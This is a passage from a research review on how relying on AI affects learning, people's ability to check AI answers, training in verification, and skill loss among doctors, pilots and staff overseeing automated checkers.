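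| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the AI could meet that requirement without knowing any fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, a short test beforehand decided who stayed in. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

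People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so those with the AI may have done worse because they had missed about a dozen problems' worth of practice, or because they had become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slow. The skipping fits this explanation, though pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people also lost no money by skipping. If people are just as impatient when checking answers, they may stop doing even the checks they know how to do, such as multiplying out the payments on two loans, which is easy but tedious. The experiments didn't test this, or whether the effect lasts beyond a few minutes.

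In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had it. The pattern looks like the one among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, but the sample is much larger.

However, the remaining 12% said they hadn't used the AI at all, and they solved 89%. The group without AI had almost the same experience but solved only 77%. The AI can hardly have caused that difference, so people who choose to use AI in different ways must differ in other respects, which a pretest of three easy problems didn't reveal. Such differences probably also explain some of the gap between asking for answers and asking for hints, and some of the gaps between the six patterns among the programmers.

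### AI in real courses

Using a sidebar that supplies answers for ten minutes is very different from taking a course, and some trials in schools and universities have had much better results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. Half of the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the aims and wrote opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs, and the class then discussed their work. Scores in the classes that used Gemini rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49.

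Pupils in the trial rarely used Gemini to avoid thinking. Only 5% of their conversations were mainly about getting answers, and about 2% of Gemini's messages gave a solution directly. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write the tests. Stronger pupils gained more. Google estimates that a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a pupil who started equally far below average gained about 0.06. That fits the view that people need some knowledge of a subject to learn from an AI, although weaker pupils may also have had more trouble reading the replies.

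The strongest evidence that people can learn with AI and then manage without it comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and the students then mostly took supervised exams with pen and paper. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. Students who do better on such an exam have gained knowledge before they delegate, as Osano's rule requires, even if an AI helped them gain it. *StudentBench* (2026) is also encouraging because it found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools.

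*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years and found that pupils mostly ignored their AI tutor. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, with a tutor called Khanmigo that asked guiding questions and withheld answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the same practice achieves without AI. When the typical pupil made a mistake in an exercise session, they messaged the tutor only 17% of the time, and most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts.

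The trial therefore provides little evidence about what Khanmigo does for pupils who talk to it. It suggests that many people won't question an AI even when they can, which is a problem for plans that depend on everyone doing so. More structure might help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment in which the most promising results came when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Even then, the gain on a later test was barely significant and came mainly from one of the exercises they had practised.

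An AI tutor at the University of Maryland seems to have done harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the tutor than in sections of the same course without it, and participation on the course website was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Students may have used the tutor in place of discussions and exercises that taught them more. But final grades often include marks for coursework and participation, so lower grades don't necessarily mean the students knew less. An exam like the ones in the 19-university trial would have been a clearer test of what they knew.

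Students seem to do better when an instructor builds the AI into the work than when they merely get access to it, but the trials also differ in age group, subject, country and model. Walker and colleagues collected 1,686 papers, 52 of which could test cause and effect. They conclude that students seem to learn more when they use AI to understand material than when they have it produce their work, but that neither use helps consistently.

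In one study in the review, Brazilian undergraduates who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who used ordinary resources. In another, American undergraduates who used AI to learn an unfamiliar technical topic knew more than those who used ordinary resources, both immediately and a week later. The Brazilians who used ChatGPT had spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 for the others, so they may have learned less only because they studied for less time. That would still be an effect of using AI, but a teacher could deal with it by setting more work.

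### Knowing a subject and reasoning in general

Almost all of these studies measured whether people had learned specific material, such as fractions or Trio. There is much less evidence on the broader worry people often have about AI, that its users will lose the ability to reason or never gain it.

In a Taiwanese experiment with 90 tenth-graders, included by Walker and colleagues, students who did inquiry exercises with ChatGPT's Study Mode, which prompts them with questions, scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than those who had feedback from classmates. In a German experiment, 91 university students researched a scientific topic with either ChatGPT or Google, and the ChatGPT users gave weaker reasoning for their recommendations. That experiment covered only one task with an early chatbot, so it doesn't show that they had become worse at reasoning. Surveys have also linked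 frequent AI use with weaker critical thinking, but Shen and Tamkin point out that these may not capture cause and effect. People who dislike thinking hard may simply use AI more.

If Willingham is right that people reason badly about subjects they don't know, the distinction between not learning a subject and not learning to reason matters less than it seems. Somebody who used AI to get through ten subjects without learning them would reason badly about all ten. But if general reasoning is a separate skill, the same person might know nothing about loans and still think to ask what the AI had left out.

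None of these trials measured checking directly. Shen and Tamkin's questions on finding errors come closest, but somebody checking an AI's work has to decide whether there is an error at all. A direct test would mix right answers with wrong ones and count how often people reject the right ones as well as how often they catch the wrong ones. People who score lower on a quiz may still know enough to check an AI's answers. Most of the undergraduates who couldn't prove the theorem about multiples of 3 then judged other people's proofs fairly well.

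### People who grow up with AI

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody who has used chatbots since early childhood has reached adulthood yet. None of the 52 studies in Walker and colleagues' review follows people who have grown up with AI, though the review wasn't a search for every long-term study. Most of the studies last between an hour and a semester, and Walker and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI can produce long-term gains. The Tennessee study was unusually long, at two years, but its pupils hardly used the tutor.

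Records of ordinary schoolwork cover a longer period. One of the reviewed papers, by Rismanchian and colleagues, uses 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, from before and after ChatGPT's release. It compares written problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which are harder to paste. After the release, older students spent less time on the written problems when working without supervision. On supervised questions about material they had already covered, the odds of a right answer to a written problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who would have got 80% of the written problems right, that is a fall to about 75%.

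FutureEd notes that a single study like this can't establish how much students use AI for schoolwork or how far it harms their learning. But the study covers students who decided for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so it is a better guide to everyday use than a trial in which teachers planned every session.

The short-term results could understate or overstate the lasting harm. Small losses might add up, because a pupil who is weak on fractions will find algebra harder, and then everything that depends on algebra. The losses might also fade if people learn a subject properly once they need it or get better at using AI to learn.

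To find out whether relying on AI keeps judgement from forming, a study would have to follow children for ten years or more. It would need logs of what they asked AI to do, because "uses AI every day" covers both having it write an essay and having it explain a proof. It would also need a comparison group, which would be harder to get. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, on a task that took about an hour. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite a stricter warning. No school could keep children away from AI for a decade. Researchers could instead randomly assign the age at which schools bring AI into lessons, though use at home would blur the comparison. If a third of the late starters used AI as much as the early starters, a true difference of 9 points would be measured as 6.

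At about age 20, all participants would work without AI on subjects they had studied and on reasoning problems from a subject none of them had studied. They would then check a mix of right and wrong AI answers, some with a bounded check available and some without. The results would show whether people who started using AI early are worse at the subjects, at reasoning, at checking, or at none of these.

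The researchers should then teach the people who did badly. If a few weeks of lessons brought them level with the others, never having learned the skill would be a minor problem, but the objection to early reliance on AI would be much stronger if they needed years. Trained professionals who lose a skill through lack of practice can return to an ability they once had, so their recovery can't show how long people who never learned it would need.

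It would also help to know how well people checked answers before AI was common. Old exam results show how well earlier students did unaided, but rarely how well they spotted mistakes in somebody else's work. Researchers could still measure this in young adults who finished most of their schooling before 2022, though each year fewer of them will be the right age to compare.

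## Whether checking can be taught as a skill of its own

Students who rely on AI often learn less about the subject they use it for. That would matter much less if schools could teach checking separately, as supporters of supervising AI hope. Several experiments have trained people to check without teaching them the subject first, and the most encouraging of these involved checking websites.

### Leaving the page

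Professional fact-checkers seem to have a skill of this kind. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared how 10 of them, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged live websites on social and political issues. Easily faked features, such as an official appearance, often fooled the historians and students. According to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*, historians and students tended to read "vertically", staying on the original page. The fact-checkers read "laterally", skimming the page and then opening new tabs to see what other sites said about it.

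In Education Week (2023), Wineburg gives the example of ILSI, a nutrition research institute with links to food companies. Someone could study its website for hours without learning that Mars, the maker of M&M's, left because it didn't "want to be involved in advocacy-led studies". A search in another tab can reveal this in a minute.

The historians had spent years learning to weigh evidence, yet fact-checkers who weren't specialists in the topics did better. This suggests that people can check claims in a subject they don't know well. But the fact-checkers knew a lot about online sources and how search engines work. Stanford News (2017) reports that even historians and students who left the page didn't always search well, for instance because they forgot to put quotation marks around a phrase.

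Schools can teach at least some of the skill of checking. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) had high-school teachers in one city give six one-hour lessons over three months. A later summary of the study describes it as a cluster-randomised trial, meaning that whole groups of students were assigned to the lessons at random. It reports that students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging whether online content was credible. "Significantly" only means that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the gain could still be small.

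Self-reports from a college course suggest a small change in habits. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, 230 students rated how often they used four checking habits, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The average rose from 3.36 to 3.54 among the 136 who had lessons in lateral reading, and from 3.22 to 3.28 among the rest. The difference between those gains is about 0.14 standard deviations, and most of it came from one habit, finding out who publishes a site. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports gains among school pupils too, though only 316 of the 2,278 pupils who took the course were in classes with a matched comparison group.

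All this concerns websites, and an AI's answer is harder to read laterally because there may be no publisher whose reputation the user can look up. The habit of leaving the page could still help. If the borrower opens a new tab and enters both loans into a comparison calculator, he will see that the 5% loan costs £371 more, even if he didn't know that a loan's length mattered.

### Warning people about AI

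AI-literacy courses teach people how AI works and where it fails, in the hope that they will check its answers better. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a very short one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. The study randomly assigned each student to read either a brief description of ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered its limitations and how to use it wisely. The students then worked through eight maths puzzles, each shown with a solution from ChatGPT. Four of the solutions were wrong.

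| Text | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | $d'$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief description | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.7 |
| Limitations and advice | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.4 |

The difference in wrong solutions rejected could easily be chance, while the difference in right ones probably isn't. So the longer text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right from wrong. (The fall in $d'$ is only a hint, with so few students.)

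The mistakes were obvious. One puzzle gave four people's ages as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's solution made one of them 6. In another, ChatGPT worked out that an object weighed −200 grams. More than half of the students accepted each of these solutions. They had spent only about four minutes on the longer text, so a proper course might work better. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance.

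Urging people to be sceptical doesn't seem to work either. Peters and Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study, reports that calls for scepticism didn't improve people's performance and tended to make it worse.

A two-hour workshop had better results, perhaps because pupils practised something. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended the workshop. There, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply, and asked for more if it fell short. Two days later, all 116 worked on six science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

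After using one of these incomplete prompts, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's replies more accurately, and their own final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3). The workshop hadn't used these science problems, so the habit carried over to new material, at least for two days. But attendance depended on timetables, and 27 pupils who attended then missed the test, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Noticing that a reply is incomplete is also easier than noticing that it is wrong.

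Asking people how much they have learned is a bad way to judge such courses. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who had played the part of an AI in training rated their AI literacy higher than a comparison group did. But the French pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes barely tracked how well they did. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

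### Doctors with twenty hours of training

The doctors in a trial in Pakistan knew their subject and had also taken a longer course on AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues describe 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors. According to the trial listing on MedPath, they intended trained doctors to be able to identify these errors.

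Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. That is an average over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

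This is strong evidence that medical knowledge plus 20 hours of AI training doesn't stop doctors from following an AI's mistakes. But every doctor in the trial had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done much worse.

The training didn't get doctors to make full use of good advice either. In an earlier trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors with an AI scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, but the AI alone beat the doctors who used it by 11.5 points. Those doctors must have ignored some good advice or failed to ask for it.

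Showing doctors where to look has worked better. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI saw ChatGPT's recommendations, again with errors in three of the six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Like the students who reread the faulty proofs, some of these doctors could probably recognise an error once they had a reason to look for it. However, the three models may share ChatGPT's mistakes, and the trial didn't test whether doctors who had used the traffic light checked any better once it was removed.

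### Practice with feedback

Participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments became much better at overruling an AI when they were given both payment and feedback. But feedback can teach people how far to trust an adviser without teaching them to check its advice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, hard enough that students got only 47% right in a preliminary test. Each person then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to defend a particular answer. Before the last question, the AI had defended the right answer every time for some people and the wrong answer every time for others.

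People learned to tell these AIs apart when they found out after each conversation whether they had been right. They followed the one with the good record 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference.

The people who received feedback had learned about the AI's track record but showed little sign of having learned to judge its arguments, because the AI was generally about as persuasive when it argued for a wrong answer as for a right one. People resisted wrong answers better only when they were already very confident. An AI that is always wrong is also much easier to detect than one that is wrong once in a hundred answers.

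Feedback may still help people give up a bad method. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) had people guess which of two texts an AI had written. Those who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. A few people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they kept applying a rule that favoured the wrong text. Someone who always picks the loan with the lower rate is also relying on a bad rule, and seeing the totals for a few pairs of loans might lead them to drop it.

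### Answering before the AI does

Designers can also build the checking into the software. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes cognitive forcing, in which users have to give their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a case in which three prompts of this sort made no difference when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The prompts were particularly ineffective for participants who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may be the people who most need the help.

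Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer gives users something to compare it with. This helps because people often check only when an answer conflicts with what they think, as the learners with the faulty statistics chatbot reported. But it doesn't help someone who would make the same mistake as the AI. The borrower would have chosen the 5% loan himself, so the AI's agreement would only have reassured him.

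Asking about assumptions might suit him better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance more than the other prompts did, without making the task feel harder. A borrower who has to list the assumptions in the AI's comparison might notice that the two loans end in different years.

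People who answer before seeing the AI's answer don't necessarily learn to manage without it. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) cites three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. People did learn from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation.

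### "Always verify"

Schools and employers commonly tell people to verify everything an AI produces. Michael Rowe (2026) argues in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* that this advice defeats itself. He believes institutions expect it to give students practice at checking and to show them, through the errors they find, that AI can't be trusted.

That discovery depends on students finding errors. As AI improves, they find fewer, and the remaining errors are the plausible ones, which students are worst at spotting. A student who checks an answer and finds nothing wrong trusts the AI a little more, whether the answer was right or the student missed the mistake. Checking also takes effort and is rarely rewarded. Psychologists call it extinction when a habit fades because it is no longer rewarded, and Rowe thinks the advice does this to checking.

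The error rate that a user sees is the true error rate multiplied by the user's hit rate. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and the user catches 20% of its errors, he sees it fail in 2% of its answers. If $e$ is the error rate, $h$ the hit rate, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of a check, checking is worthwhile when

$$e \times h \times L > c$$

This leaves out the cost of false alarms, which makes checking look slightly better than it is. Suppose a check takes £1 worth of the user's time:

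| True error rate | Hit rate | Error rate the user sees | Loss per error | Saved per £1 check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | £100 | £2 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | £100 | £0.20 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.6% | £100 | £0.60 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | £10,000 | £20 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a user with £100 at stake is right to stop checking. Checking would cost him £1 and save him only 20p on average, because he misses most of the errors. Even if he caught every error, he would only break even.

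Much of the extra confidence users gain as models improve is justified, although Rowe says better models increasingly lead users to misplaced confidence. A user who sees an error rate of 0.2% when the true rate is 1% underestimates it by 0.8 percentage points, while one who sees 2% when the true rate is 10% underestimates it by 8. Users can't underestimate the error rate by more than the rate itself, so the largest possible underestimate shrinks as the AI improves.

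His argument is much stronger when the losses are large. Suppose the same user, after a year of £100 questions, asks the AI about a £10,000 decision. Based on the errors he has seen, he would expect to lose £20 on average by trusting it, but the true figure is £100. A £1 check would now save him £20, but he may have lost the habit. Rowe gives a satnav as an example of something people sensibly trust without checking, but a satnav's mistake loses the driver ten minutes and is soon noticed, while a bad loan does more damage and takes longer to notice.

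Nobody seems to have tested whether telling students to verify everything makes them more trusting. Trattner cites research showing that people watch an automated aid less closely once it has proved reliable, and that people who have experienced its failures check it more than people who have only heard about them. Both findings fit Rowe's account. But Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the start, and that good experiences didn't increase their reliance much. Students may already trust AI when they first hear the advice. If so, the advice merely fails to change their minds.

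### Knowing what can be checked

Rowe would rather teach students to tell which claims they can check themselves and which they can accept only by trusting the source, and to focus on the checks that are worth doing. A borrower with this skill would calculate the total of the payments and treat "this loan suits you" as an opinion.

A brief lesson can make people choosier about what they ask an AI. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without university degrees. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT risky health questions, without putting them off low-risk ones. This effect was much better targeted than the Estonian students' general suspicion, but the study measured only what people intended to do.

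Knowing what can be checked takes some subject knowledge, though. A borrower has to know that lenders state their monthly payments before he can think of checking an answer against them. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 papers on using AI in research and reports that they treat knowledge of the field as a prerequisite for judging AI output. This mostly shows what researchers believe, since a review of the skills that papers mention can't establish which skills are necessary.

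Teachers can also make checking more rewarding by planting errors, as the programming course in Auckland did. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and a teacher plants errors in another 9% of its answers, a student who catches 20% of errors is back to finding two in every hundred answers. The teacher can then reveal the eight the student missed, whereas an ordinary user would never hear about missed errors. But students may come to expect an AI to be wrong far more often than it is, and start rejecting right answers.

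Trattner's theory suggests a way round this, which is to set tasks that students can't complete by copying the AI's answer, even when it is right. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, and the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. The AI correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. A student asked for a verdict can copy that, but one asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict has to notice that it studied the wrong people. With the loans, a teacher could ask whether a £300 or a £400 arrangement fee would make the three-year loan the more expensive one. Copying "The three-year loan is cheaper" wouldn't answer that, so the student would have to work out the £371 difference in cost.

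Trattner predicts that students who do such tasks will be better at judging claims months later, and that it won't matter whether they think the AI is reliable, because the task makes them check either way. He has only simulated this. He also assumes that after every claim, students get a correct explanation from a source other than the AI. Teachers can provide these explanations, but people mostly don't get them in everyday life.

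In *The best way to teach students to think about AI?*, Bidar (2026) describes her business course at the University of Queensland, where students defend an assigned position in a live debate before they consult an AI. They then ask the AI for the strongest counterargument and write about where it is right and where it overreaches. Because they have just defended a position, they have reasons of their own to test the AI's argument against, and they probably want to find its faults. This could make them unfair to a good argument, so Bidar gives the highest marks to those who can also explain when the AI had a point. She reports that students' judgement of AI improved, but her evidence is their reflections and marks, and she had no comparison group. The students were also studying the subject they debated, so the course can't show that checking works without subject knowledge.

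### Whether training lasts and transfers

According to Trattner's summary of earlier research on false claims, the benefits of corrections, media-literacy lessons and similar methods had faded within weeks or months in studies that followed people up. An exception is a set of rules for assessing claims about medical treatments. People who learned these rules from school lessons or a podcast still benefited a year later. One possible reason is that a specific rule, such as asking whether a treatment was compared with anything, is easier to remember and use than general advice to be careful.

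Using an AI checker regularly may not build the skill by itself. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a study by Rani and colleagues in which talking to an AI improved people's judgements of claims at the time, but the judgements they made before each session did not improve over the four weeks.

Transfer between subjects is possible but unreliable. Trattner cites a 1991 experiment by Fong and Nisbett in which people learned a statistical rule in one field and used it in another. But most people who had read the fortress story didn't think of using it on the tumour problem. The French pupils did transfer a habit, but they were in the same school, using the same kind of chatbot, two days later.

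Trattner has proposed a trial that would test part of this. Some people would practise judging claims with an AI that gives its verdict first, some with an AI that shows evidence and asks for their judgement before giving its verdict, and some without AI. A fourth group would do something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. The trial would show which kind of practice leaves people best at judging claims, but it couldn't compare practice with studying the subject, because no group would do that.

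To settle the dispute, researchers could randomly assign people to ten hours of lessons in checking AI answers, in personal finance, or in something irrelevant. The lessons in checking would use examples from many subjects, but none from finance. Six months later, with no reminder of what they had learned, everyone would judge AI answers about loans and about a subject that none of the courses had covered, such as drug doses. As in the experiment with nurses and mortgage advisers, most of the answers would be right, and only some of the errors would have a bounded check.

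The trial would have to be fairly large. Trattner estimates that it takes about 530 people per group to show that two kinds of practice lead to scores within 2 percentage points of each other. If scores varied as much as in his simulation, about 85 per group would usually be enough to detect a 5-point gain from the checking course over the irrelevant one.

If people who took the checking course caught more errors in both subjects than the group taught something irrelevant, without rejecting more right answers, they would have learned a skill that doesn't depend on knowing the subject. The experiments so far suggest they would catch more errors such as a wrong total. People who had studied personal finance would probably be better at spotting an unsuitable loan, though ten hours might not be enough for them either.

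## How much human ability to keep when AI does the checking

In the automated factories of the early 1980s, machines did much of the work while people watched them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that this gave operators two jobs: noticing when the automatic system went wrong and taking over.

An experienced operator can move a chemical process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots. Physical skills fade without use, so operators who have spent years only watching may control the plant like beginners. They also have to take over just when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, which Bainbridge illustrates by asking readers to think of a subject they passed an exam in at school and haven't thought about since.

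After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail. If a plant uses a computer because the computer makes better decisions than people, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in. An organisation that has one AI check another's work is in much the same position. If the checker is good, most people never need to find the errors themselves, but somebody may have to when it fails.

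### Skill loss among doctors, pilots and accountants

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a trained person's ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. In the three months before the AI was installed, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

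That difference is unlikely to be chance, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But as well as introducing the AI, the centres did more examinations. Their total rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, which was also lower than before, though that drop could be chance. Such tools raised detection by about 8 percentage points in randomised trials, so either the doctors had become much worse or something else, such as busier clinics, had lowered detection on all days.

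Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. If so, the doctors might recover much faster than people who had lost the skill.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians, and two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, though the trial can't rule out a real fall of about five percentage points.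 AI had also barely changed these doctors' results while they used it, so they may not have come to depend on it. The Polish doctors' unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, so that effect may have been temporary.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline over three years at one centre. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. A letter about the data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. That would be a problem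 with how doctors use the tool and wouldn't show that they had lost skill.

Studies of pilots give more detail about which skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly fine, although only two ever practised with all the main flying aids off. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising instrument failures. Without the navigation computer, they missed an assigned altitude 5 times out of 32, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks.

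Checking an AI's answer is more like working out where a plane is than like holding it steady, so Casner and colleagues' result is a bad sign for people who stop checking. But they had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach to landing and found that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) found that 30 airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for their own licence.

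Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a clearer case of forgetting. A group of accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they no longer knew how to do several routine parts of their work.

### Why a better checker can leave people less able

An organisation can lose skills like these without being careless. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model one that weighs the cost of keeping its staff in practice against the harm from errors they would miss. The model measures ability with $d'$, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate once both are converted to positions on the bell curve: $z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$. If the staff and an AI checker have independent evidence about each answer, the squares of their $d'$ values add up:

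$$d'^2 = B + K + G$$

$B$ is what people without special training can contribute, which Gan and Gan set at 0.25. $K$ is the skill staff have gained from training and practice. $G$ is the AI checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails.

The better the AI checker is, the less the organisation gains from more skilled staff while the AI works. For example, suppose the staff have a skill of 2, and they and the AI together wrongly flag 5% of right answers. Raising the staff's skill to 3 increases the share of errors caught from 68.3% to 75.8% with a weak AI checker ($G = 2.25$), but only from 99.6% to 99.7% with a strong one ($G = 16$).

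Skill is still valuable if the AI fails. With no AI checker at all, the same improvement would raise detection from 44% to 56%. But in the model, a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, while 15% of skill fades every period, and practice costs money because people work more slowly than AI. So the organisation keeps less skill as its checker improves. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations after a long period without a failure:

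| AI checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no special training would catch 12.6% of errors, so the staff with the best AI checker start not far above that. They improve quickly because the organisation begins retraining them immediately.

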